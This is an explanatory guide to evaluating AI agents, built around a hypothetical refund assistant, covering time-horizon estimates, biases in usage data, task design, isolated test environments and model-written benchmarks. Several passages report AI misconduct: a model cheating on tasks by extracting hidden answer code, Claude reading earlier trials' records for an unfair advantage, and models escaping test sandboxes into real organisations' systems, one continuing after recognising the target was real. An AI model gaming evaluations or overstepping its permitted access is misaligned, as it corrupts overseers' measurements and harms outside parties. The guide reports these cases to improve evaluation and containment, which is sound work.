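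These two figures look like METR's but are based on weaker measurements. No one timed people doing the tasks, and no code checked the results, so a refund that was announced but never issued could count as a success. Anthropic compared Claude's judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and claims only that Claude's are directionally accurate.

The 19-hour figure is also an extrapolation, which is risky when the line falls slowly, because a small change in slope can move the estimate by hours. For illustration, a line that starts at 69% and loses one percentage point per hour reaches 50% at 19 hours, but if it loses 0.8 points per hour, it reaches 50% at about 24 hours.

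The API figure of 3.5 hours depends on what counts as one observation. Claude judged 49% of all the API records successful and estimated the average human time at 1.7 hours. A least-squares line through the individual records would pass through that point, so if it sloped downwards it would cross 50% before 1.7 hours. The 3.5 hours comes from a line through types of work, where a rare type can influence the result out of proportion to its share of the traffic.

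Anthropic suggests that the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours probably has more to do with the form of the records than with what Claude can do. An API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, in which the user can break the job into steps, notice mistakes and ask again. If so, the 19-hour figure reflects what Claude and a user can do together, rather than what Claude can do in one reply, as the 3.5-hour figure does.

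OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives newer estimates of how often coding agents succeed at the company's own research work. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25%).

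The formula above converts these percentages into rough horizons. Placing each group at the middle of its range on the logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16, because the October curve is flatter. These estimates are tentative, because each curve is based on only two points and the 80% figures lie far outside the data. The small rise at 80% does agree with a critique by Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam attributes the slower growth to the messiness of real work, and the effect of messiness that Kwa and colleagues measured is consistent with this explanation.

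### Human time, running time and time between interventions

Researchers can also use real records to measure how long agents work by themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) did this for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The researchers timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, had a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

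At that time, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Anthropic sets this beside a 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes and warns that the two aren't directly comparable. A version of the shop's monthly check shows why (all three numbers are illustrative):

| Quantity | Monthly check | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 6 hours | The job, and the experience of the person timed |
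| Running time | 50 minutes | The speed of the model and of the shop's systems |
| Time between interventions | 10 minutes | How often the agent asks and how closely someone watches |

The assistant stops four times to ask about a missing entry, so its 50 minutes of work are split into five ten-minute stretches. If the shop switches to a model that works twice as fast and asks the same questions, the stretches shrink to five minutes. Someone looking only at turn lengths would think the new assistant was less independent, although it does the same job with the same help.

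METR measures its horizon in human time. It says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. At seven times human speed, five hours of human work would take 43 minutes, so speed could explain the whole gap between five hours and 42 minutes.

Two findings in the study give some support to Anthropic's conclusion that people give Claude less latitude than it could handle, though the comparison with METR can't support it. First, the length of the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were learning to trust models they already had. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could also explain the second finding, and Claude itself judged whether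 the tasks succeeded.

The time between interventions also depends on the user's habits. New Claude Code users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, because they had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The shop's manager should find out whether anyone was watching before she treats long stretches of uninterrupted work as evidence of the model's ability.

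### Why usage doesn't show the limit

When users choose which tasks to give a model, their choices can inflate its success rate, just as the shop's failure rate would fall if customers stopped asking for exchanges. Anthropic raises this problem about its own estimates, which are based on tasks its users chose, whereas METR assigns every model a fixed set of tasks.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 100 eight-hour jobs come up, and that the assistant would complete 30 of them if it got them all and worked alone. The employees have a fair idea of what it is good at. They hand over 24 of the 30 jobs it can do and 16 of the 70 it can't. The records then contain 40 eight-hour jobs with 24 successes, a rate of 60%, although the true rate is 30%. These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation applies to any such case:

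observed odds = true odds × (share of doable jobs handed over / share of other jobs handed over)

Here the true odds that a job is doable are 30 to 70. The employees delegate 80% of the doable jobs and about 23% of the others, so they are about 3.5 times as likely to delegate a job that will work. Multiplying 30/70 by 3.5 gives 1.5, so the odds that a delegated job will work are 60 to 40. The employees can produce this difference without being experts at predicting success.

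Employees can produce the same 60% by correcting the assistant's errors, even if they don't choose which jobs to hand over. Suppose they give the assistant all 100 jobs and it gets 30 right on its own. They spot mistakes in 30 of the other 70 and help the assistant finish those correctly. An evaluator who scores each whole conversation will count 60 successes.

Splitting a long job into shorter parts doesn't help by itself. On the curve from earlier, an agent with a four-hour horizon completes 33% of eight-hour jobs and 67% of two-hour ones. Splitting an eight-hour job into four two-hour parts means all four must succeed, and the chance of that is only 20% (0.67⁴). Splitting helps when someone checks each part and asks for a second attempt if the first was wrong. If the attempts are independent, each part then succeeds 89% of the time and the whole job about 63%. In practice the gain is probably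 smaller, since METR's GPT-5 agent failed some tasks on every attempt. Splitting can also hide the job's length, because if the employee opens a new conversation for each part, the records contain four two-hour tasks and no eight-hour task.

Usage data can also make a model look worse than it is. People may bring Claude the tasks they couldn't manage alone, which Anthropic found was more common on Claude.ai than in API traffic. They may also give a better model harder tasks, which could keep the success rate flat. Anthropic therefore warns that a more capable model won't necessarily do better on the company's plot. Usage data still measures how well Claude works for people on the tasks they currently give it, but someone other than the user has to choose the tasks to find the model's limits.

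For the shop, that means listing the jobs its employees did last month, drawing some at random before anyone considers which would suit the assistant, and having the assistant do them without help on a copy of the shop's systems. If the test is meant to measure what an employee and the assistant can do together, the employee may help, but the job should still be assigned rather than chosen by the employee.

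METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of that second kind. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Participants could not choose their task or model, so those choices can't explain the difference. However, the result covers only one task.

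### Running out of long tasks

Measuring long tasks directly became harder during 2026 as models approached the limits of the test. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR had released a new version of the suite in January, with more long tasks. On that version, the commentary *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models released since 2024 at about 3.5 months, down from seven months in the original estimate. The newer figure implies roughly a tenfold increase per year. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

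An evaluator needs enough tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the data barely constrain the curve at that end, and a few results can move the horizon a long way. The same problem had already come up at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier suite, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra passes noticeably raised a model's horizon.

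In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually marks such trials as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

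The 11.3-hour figure, which counts cheating as failure, is the better measure of what the model will finish under the rules. A shop would also count a refund as a failure if the assistant got it through by tampering with the approval check. As an estimate of ability, 11.3 hours may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if cheating had been impossible. The 270-hour figure mostly reflects how easy the scoring was to exploit.

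Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of human time. Five people attempting one 100-hour task would spend up to 500 hours on it, about a fifth of all the human time in the original study. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer than the old ones by estimated human time, and some as more open-ended. Capabilities that code can check kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where success takes judgement. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

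## Writing test tasks and building their environments

The support manager now has a list of failures from real conversations and some idea of which jobs are too long for the assistant. Before writing any tasks, she should write down the claim she wants the results to support, which is that the assistant applies the refund policy, including by refusing refunds the policy doesn't allow. She can then use each part of the claim to decide which tasks the suite needs. "The assistant is good at refunds" would be too vague, since almost any set of refund tasks would seem to support it.

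Researchers often build benchmarks without a widely accepted definition of what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only about four in ten benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. About 53% came with evidence that they measured the intended concept, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers only papers from leading conferences, so it misses benchmarks that companies publish on their own.

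### From the claim to a plan

The next step is to list the situations the claim covers and decide how many tasks each one gets. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start. A plan for 40 refund tasks might look like this, with each request counted in one row only (all numbers are illustrative):

| Situation | Share of real requests | Correct ending | Tasks | Passed |
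|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well within 30 days, up to $100 | 70% | Refund | 10 | 9 |
| Well past 30 days | 14% | Refusal | 10 | 7 |
| Well within 30 days, above $100 | 10% | Handover to an employee | 8 | 6 |
| Delivered 28 to 32 days ago | 4% | Depends on the exact date | 8 | 4 |
| Customer fails the identity check | 2% | No refund | 4 | 4 |

If the manager had copied the proportions of real traffic, 28 of the 40 tasks would have been easy refunds and only one or two would have tested the deadline. The plan gives more room to rare situations where mistakes are likely or expensive. As a result, the raw pass rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%, doesn't estimate how often the assistant handles real requests correctly. For that, she weights each row by its share of the traffic:

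estimated success = sum of (share of requests × pass rate)

= 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 1.00 ≈ 84%

The 50% pass rate near the deadline is probably more useful to her than either total, though eight tasks give only a rough estimate.

The plan should also spread difficulty across the rows. If every angry customer appears in a refusal task, a low pass rate on refusals might reflect trouble with angry customers rather than with refusing. Bean and colleagues describe a similar problem with tests that reuse questions from AIME, a maths exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. A shop that copied its tasks from a staff training manual would have the same problem if the manual's customers all remember their order numbers.

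Some builders use a model to remove easy tasks. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) ran a fairly small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, three times on each candidate programming task and dropped most of the tasks it solved every time. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but it probably lowers that model's score more than other models' scores, because that model failed nearly all the remaining tasks at least once.

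### Rules for a single task

Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. The task description also has to make clear everything the graders check. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical command-line work, showed that builders can easily break this rule. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, an agent can fail with a correct script.

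The builder should also write a reference solution, an answer known to work, and run it through the graders. If it doesn't pass, the task or a grader is broken. The same is usually true when a strong model fails a task in all of many trials.

The most common failure in the shop's complaints was counting the 30 days from the order date. The middle column below shows what a hurried first attempt to turn this failure into a task might look like.

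| Part | First draft | Revised task |
|---|---|---|
| Database | A kettle ordered "a while ago" | A $40 kettle ordered 38 days ago and delivered 12 days ago, with the practice shop's date fixed |
| Customer's brief | Ask for a refund | The kettle arrived cracked; give the correct name and postcode; ask for the money back on the original card; say yes if asked to confirm |
| Assistant's instructions | "Refunds within 30 days" | "Refunds within 30 days of delivery. Tell the customer the amount." |
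| Graders | The assistant fetches the policy before the order, and its reply includes "30 days from delivery" | The database has one new refund, for $40 to the original card, and no other changes; the reply states the amount |
| Reference solution | None | A script that verifies the customer, checks the order and policy, gets a yes, issues the refund and states the amount |

Two experts couldn't agree on the first draft because it leaves unclear whether a refund is due. Its policy is also ambiguous, so an assistant that counts days from the order date would be following a reasonable reading of its instructions. If the shop's real instructions have the same wording, the shop should fix them before blaming the model.

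The dates in the revised task make the two ways of counting give different answers. If the customer had ordered the kettle 20 days ago, an assistant with the old fault would still have issued the refund and passed. The practice shop's date also needs to stay the same in every run. Otherwise, the correct response to a task with a delivery on 1 June would be a refund in mid-June and a refusal in July, but the graders would still mark a refund as correct.

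The first draft would also fail an assistant that looked up the order before the policy, even though that sequence works just as well. Anthropic finds checks on the exact order of tool calls too rigid and generally prefers to grade what the agent produced. But a grader can fairly check that the assistant verified the customer's identity and got an explicit yes before the refund, because the shop's policy requires both steps to come first.

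Graders that pass the reference solution may still pass a wrong answer. The manager can check for this by running the graders on two more scripts, one that does nothing and one that repeats the original mistake.

### Testing both when to act and when not to

A suite that tests only one side of a decision encourages developers to push the system too far towards that side. When Anthropic was building web search for Claude.ai, the team wanted Claude to avoid unnecessary searches but still do extensive research when a question called for it. Tests that only checked whether Claude searched when it should would have rewarded a model that searched for almost everything. The team therefore wrote queries that need a search, such as one about the weather, and queries that don't, such as "who founded Apple?" Finding the right balance still took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

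Coding agents have a similar problem. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from real software projects after applying the correct fix to the code. The code needed no further change, but the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. When the researchers told the agents to reproduce the bug first and leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%.

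The new instruction also left the agents' success on ordinary, unfixed bugs about the same, so it would have looked like a clear improvement on a suite with both fixed and unfixed bugs. But on 150 other tasks, where someone had tried and failed to fix the bug, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone 94% of the time with the new instruction, up from 77%. A balanced suite therefore needs cases near the boundary as well as clear examples from each side. For the shop, these would include a customer who is owed money, one who has already received it, and one who has received $20 of the $40 she is owed.

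The shop should also report separate pass rates for tests where the assistant should give a refund and tests where it should refuse one. An assistant that refunds everyone and one that refuses everyone would both score 50% on a suite with equal numbers of each test, although they need opposite corrections.

### Tasks written by working professionals

A company can usually write tasks about its own product, but a developer that wants to measure useful work across the economy needs people who do that work to write the tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI collected 1,320 such tasks. OpenAI first selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, it chose 44 occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mostly of computer work.

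They then recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in the occupation, and 14 on average. Candidates had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one applicant in ten contributed tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work based on something the expert had produced on the job. The experts matched their requests to the tasks listed for their occupation in O*NET, which helped the researchers check how much of each occupation's work the requests covered.

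A model screened each submission for problems such as missing files or work that looked too simple, but the experts could ignore its suggestions. A generalist then checked that the task met the project's requirements. Next, a reviewer from the same occupation checked that it was representative and that a colleague could do it with the materials provided. Another reviewer worked with the author on revisions. Every task received at least three human reviews, and five on average. The experts who later graded the work still rated about 8% of tasks as underspecified.

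Patwardhan and colleagues say the benchmark is expensive to build and run. The average task takes a professional 8.6 hours and is worth $391 at typical wages, so the full set takes about 11,400 hours of work worth roughly $517,000, not counting reviews. Grading adds many more hours. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts made nine comparisons per task for each model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. If they judged each pair separately, testing one model would take about 2,000 hours.

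The requests also state their requirements more fully than most real ones do. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Leaving out context as real users do conflicts somewhat with the rule that a task must state everything it grades. A builder can often resolve this by putting the missing information where the agent can find it. The customer with the cracked kettle doesn't mention the delivery date, but the task is fair because the assistant can look it up in the order record.

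### Tasks taken from finished work

Existing work can supply the request, the answer and the grader together. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, people report bugs as "issues" and submit fixes as "pull requests". *SWE-bench* (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue, came with tests and could be installed. The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its changes make the tests for the bug succeed without breaking tests that already passed. The original programmer's fix is the reference solution.

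Programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so other correct fixes may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue about a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass the test, the code must issue a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see. OpenAI hired 93 developers to check 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each, and discarded 68% of the tasks they checked.

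Automation makes it possible to collect many more tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, mainly for training agents. About 8.6 million pull requests included tests, and about 806,000 of those were linked to an issue. The researchers filtered out less promising projects and used an agent to install the remaining projects. This left 41,349 tasks with at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. They then removed tasks with unclear descriptions, ran the others three times, and dropped any whose results changed between runs.

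The installation agent cost about $1,900 in model use, and building the environments took about 26,400 hours of computing. This works out to roughly six cents and 50 minutes of computing per finished task, far less than GDPval cost, but no person checked the tasks individually. The researchers had a model label possible defects, such as tests that require a name missing from the description. Given three attempts at each of 60 sampled tasks, Gemini solved 34% of those labelled clean but only 4% of those with a suspected defect. A low score on an unfiltered set could therefore be due as much to defective tasks as to the model's limitations.

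Discarding every unclear task can skew a benchmark towards small code changes. According to Dobrovolskii and colleagues, the creators of an earlier multilingual benchmark noticed this effect when they required clear descriptions and unambiguous tests. *Longtail-SWE*, which covers 13 less commonly tested languages, repairs unclear tasks where it can. A model attempts the task, and a second model compares the attempt with the description, the tests and the original fix. If the task is at fault, a third model corrects the tests or adds a clarification that doesn't give away the solution. The 237 tasks that reached the final review had gone through an average of 4.2 rounds of repair. In that review, people assisted by models removed another 35.

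The researchers have a rule for revised tasks that any builder can use. If only the tests change, they rescore the stored solutions. If the task description changes, they run new attempts, because the old ones responded to a different request.

The shop can also write tasks from past conversations in which an employee corrected the assistant's decision. The conversation supplies the request, and the correction suggests the right outcome, but the manager still has to check that outcome against the policy. An employee who refunded a loyal customer on day 35 may have made a sensible exception, but an assistant that followed its instructions would fail a task based on that refund.

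### Building the environment

The refund assistant's test environment should be a copy of the shop, with a practice database and a practice payment service. Each trial has to start from a fresh copy. If the first trial refunds the kettle and the second reuses its database, the assistant will see that the customer has already been refunded and correctly decline to pay again, but the grader will mark the trial as a failure. Several trials can also fail because of one shared limit unrelated to the assistant, such as too little memory on the computer running them.

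Files left over from earlier trials can also raise scores. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials. Builders usually prevent this by running each trial in a new container, an isolated package of files and software that they can delete afterwards. For *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii and colleagues also score each solution in a second new container and discard any changes the agent made to the test files.

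The environment should include what the agent will find in deployment, but nothing left behind by earlier trials. For example, agents working on a real project would normally have its history. In one version of their experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues removed this history and made the agents install the software themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then correctly left already-fixed code alone in 50% of cases, compared with 65% in the original setup.

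The scaffold should also match the one in deployment. GPT-4's score on a smaller version of *SWE-bench* ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, according to OpenAI's 2024 report. If the shop's live assistant can retry a failed lookup, the tested one should be able to as well. The payment tool should look the same to the assistant in both versions, but the test version should write to the practice database and never contact the card company.

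### Protecting people outside the test

Isolation also protects third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

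The instructions for those tests said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm it ran the environment with. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, although one continued even after recognising that its target was real. The earliest incidents happened in April, and neither company noticed them until the review in July.

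Anthropic concludes that evaluators should check every route to the internet before testing and monitor the logs during it. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were part of the exercise would probably have helped. Instructions alone are weak protection, though, because they can misdescribe the environment, as they did here.

A refund assistant is much less likely to break into another company, but it could still pay out real money or email a stranger whose address matches one in the practice database. The shop can block all outside connections except the few the test needs, and use email addresses that cannot belong to anyone. Before the first trial and whenever the setup changes, someone should try to reach an outside website and the real payment service from inside the environment and confirm that both attempts fail.

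## Generating test questions with language models

A language model can draft hundreds of refund tasks in the time the support manager needs to write a few, but someone still has to check that each draft has a correct answer and tests something the others don't.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write 154 test sets, many of them made up of yes-or-no questions about a model's own opinions and wishes. For the simplest sets, the researchers described a trait and had a model write statements that someone with that trait would agree or disagree with. A second model estimated whether each statement fitted its label (agree or disagree), and the researchers kept the statements it was most confident about. Paid raters found the questions highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the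 labels, sometimes more often than they agreed with the labels in comparable human-written sets.

A rater can confirm that a question is sound and its label is right, but can't tell from that one question whether fifty others repeat it or whether every model will answer it correctly. Later projects ran into both problems, as well as questions whose wording gives the answer away, so most of the steps in their procedures are checks. The builder chooses source material, lists what should vary, generates drafts, removes duplicates, obtains each answer independently, filters by difficulty and has people review a sample.

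### Listing what should vary

The shop's source material is its refund policy, the descriptions of its five tools and the failures found in real conversations. If the manager only asks a model to "write 50 questions that test a refund assistant", she leaves every other choice to the model. She will probably get many questions from polite customers whose goods broke a week after delivery, and few or none about day 31.

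A grid takes those choices back. Suppose she lists five kinds of request, four kinds of customer and four kinds of order, which makes 80 combinations. Four of them might look like this (illustrative):

| Request | Customer | Order | Correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived damaged | Has every detail ready | $40, delivered 30 days ago | Refund |
| Wrong item | Insists the shop allows 90 days | $40, delivered 31 days ago | Refusal |
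| Changed her mind | Cannot find the order number | $250, delivered 12 days ago | Handover to an employee |
| Part of the order missing | Gives the wrong postcode | $40, delivered 12 days ago | No refund |

Ordinary code can first pick a combination, fill the practice database and work out the correct ending from the policy. The model then writes only the customer's brief, so an error it makes about the 30-day rule can't affect the answer key. The brief might still contradict the database, for instance by having the customer say that the parcel came yesterday.

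The manager can start with 20 of the 80 tasks. Five requests and four customers make 20 pairs, and each task covers one pair, so 20 is the fewest that can cover them all. If she chooses the 20 carefully, they also pair every request and every customer with every kind of order. They can still miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of request, customer and kind of order.

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to exam questions. They set quotas for topic, format, difficulty and whether a question is ordinary or meant to trip models up. After each batch, software counts what is missing and prompts the model to write more of it.

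Even with such controls, models repeat themselves. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generated questions from textbooks. They showed the model every question they had already accepted from a chapter and told it not to reuse the same idea or method. Afterwards, software turned each question and its answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compared the lists by cosine similarity:

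similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It dropped any question that scored above 0.90 against one it had already kept. In corporate finance this removed 104 of 790 accepted questions, or 13%.

This filter can delete tasks that the shop should keep. Suppose two tasks are about a cracked kettle, which was delivered 30 days ago in one and 31 days ago in the other. Their embeddings are nearly the same, but their correct endings are opposite. The filter would delete one of the two, even though they are the most informative pair in the suite. The manager can avoid this by comparing only tasks from the same combination in the grid.

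### Taking the answer from a document

Code can determine the correct outcome of a refund request because the policy is short and exact. For most subjects, the builder needs a document that a qualified person trusts. Islam and colleagues had experts choose five textbooks on machine learning and finance, then removed the exercises so that the model couldn't copy them.

When a model wrote questions straight from a chapter, many had only a superficial connection to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore writes a worked solution first, in which each step applies something from the chapter to an earlier result. It then writes a multiple-choice question whose solution follows those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps against the chapter and confirms that the other options are wrong. This is manageable because checking a worked solution is easier than solving the problem from scratch. A question that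 fails the final check goes back for repair, up to three times.

Of 2,080 drafts, 1,890 passed on the first attempt and 116 passed after repair. The published counts don't explain what happened to 66 of the others. Removing duplicates left 1,854 questions, at a cost of $515 in model use, or about 28 cents each. Experts then solved a random sample of 202 questions and found three wrong answers, all among the 100 questions on machine learning.

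Islam and colleagues compare this with published error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, two widely used human-written benchmarks. For machine learning alone, a sample of 100 questions is too small to support the comparison, because the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 8.5%. Across the three subjects together, the true rate is probably below 5%. The checking, which included a second sample, took 118 hours, or about 24 minutes per question. At any normal expert wage, checking the questions cost far more than generating them.

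Many kinds of work have written guidelines but no textbook or exam. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) starts from guidelines on teaching, diet and caring for people after a stroke. A model extracts the recommended practices and experts verify them. GPT-4o mini then writes a short scene in which someone violates one of the practices, without naming the practice in the scene. The question asks which practice the person violated, and the answer is known because the model wrote the scene around that practice. The wrong options are other practices from the same guidelines.

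A scene like this can easily give away the answer, so Chen and colleagues reject drafts with phrases such as "failed to", "unable to" or "ignored the guideline". For six of the 42 teaching practices, no scene passed the automatic checks. Three experts then reviewed 50 of the passing scenes from each subject and judged 96% acceptable overall. Most of the rest still contained a hint, such as a statement that someone's efforts "aren't sufficient".

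The method only partly suits the shop. The manager could generate scenes in which an assistant issues a refund without a clear yes from the customer, and ask a model what went wrong. That would test whether the model recognises a breach of the policy, but a model that reliably recognises the breach might still commit it when handling a request itself.

### Checking the answer with a logic solver

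For an agent, the answer key is often a set of rules about its actions, such as verifying the customer before paying. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) checks generated rules of this kind with a logic solver, a program that either finds a case that meets a set of logical conditions or shows that none exists. GPT-5.4 reads part of a manual and writes a scenario, together with checks on the tool calls the agent should and shouldn't make. In a separate step, it writes a formal model of the same passage, stating what must be true before each call and what the call changes. The solver then looks for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the formal model disagree.

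Suppose the shop's manual requires an identity check before any refund, but the only generated check is that the assistant refunds $40. The solver would find the sequence "look up order, issue refund", which passes the check and breaks the formal model. The suite needs another check. Now suppose a different check demands that the assistant fetch the policy before the order. The solver would find a sequence that the formal model allows and only this check rejects, so the check is probably too strict. In simplified form, the two searches are:

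checks too weak: all checks pass, and the formal model forbids the sequence

check too strict: the formal model allows the sequence, all other checks pass, and this check fails

Either search may instead reveal a mistake in the formal model. A language model decides which side to repair, and the solver runs again, for up to five rounds.

This procedure discards far more than the textbook method. Of 703 cases generated from six manuals, 285 (41%) reached the final benchmark. Most of the others had unresolved disagreements when the rounds ended. Anand and colleagues dropped those cases without reviewing them, so some may have been sound.

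They did read every case that passed, and their counts imply that they removed about a dozen of nearly 300. Some checks required an airline agent to book a flight from "New York", although the booking tool expected airport codes. Others would have failed an agent for writing "United Kingdom" in an address instead of "UK". A few scenarios came from an introductory paragraph and contained no real task. The solver accepted all of these because they were logically consistent. It compares two descriptions of the manual and never runs the tools. Anand and colleagues suggest executing a sequence that satisfies the checks, which would have exposed the airport code error, as a reference solution does for a handwritten task.

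The same language model wrote both descriptions, so it could have misread the manual the same way both times. The researchers found no such case among those that passed, but a team using the method on its own manual would have to check for this again.

### Asking several models

If there is no document or formal rule to check against, a builder can have several models answer each question and keep the answers they agree on. As an illustration, if three models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will all choose the same wrong option on about one question in 2,000. They will all be correct on about half the questions, so only about one unanimous answer in 1,000 will be wrong.

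Real models learn from similar text and make similar mistakes. If all three also misread the same 5% of questions in the same way, about 9% of their unanimous answers are wrong. Adding a fourth model with the same training doesn't help much. Adding a model from another developer may help, as may giving one of the models the source document.

Requiring unanimity also favours easy questions, because models disagree more on hard ones. Islam and colleagues examined 88 questions on which at least one of their two strongest models disagreed with the answer key. The key was wrong on only two of them, so deleting all 88 would have removed mostly sound, difficult questions.

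Zheng and colleagues use a panel of models less strictly. Ten models answer each question, and a judge model receives the question, the proposed answer and a few of the panel's replies. The judge labels the question as clean, ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly answered. The core set consists of the questions that pass both this check and a format check.

### How well models design tests

*BenchBench* compares how well different models write tests. Zheng and colleagues summarised four existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe or want). The summaries list topics, typical terms and a few sample questions. Counting versions in English and Chinese, and with and without images, there were nine variants. Six models wrote questions for every variant, and two more wrote questions only for computer science in English.

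They produced 16,669 questions, of which 14,893 (89%) reached the core set. The panel gave about 152,000 responses to the core questions. Code scored 78% of these responses, and a judge model scored the rest.

The researchers measured each question's discrimination, which is how well it separates strong models from weak ones:

discrimination of question i = correlation, across models, between a correct answer to i and the score on all other questions

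A value near zero means strong and weak models do about equally well on the question. A negative value means weaker models tend to do better, often because the answer key is wrong. But with only ten models answering, a sound question can get a negative value by chance, so the builder should read the question before deleting it.

| Model that wrote the questions | Discarded | Mean discrimination | Negative discrimination | Panel's average score |
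|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 81% |

Models that had more of their questions discarded tended to write less discriminating ones, with a correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their questions are ambiguous or wrong. That is plausible, but the correlation is based on the six models in the table, and it shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

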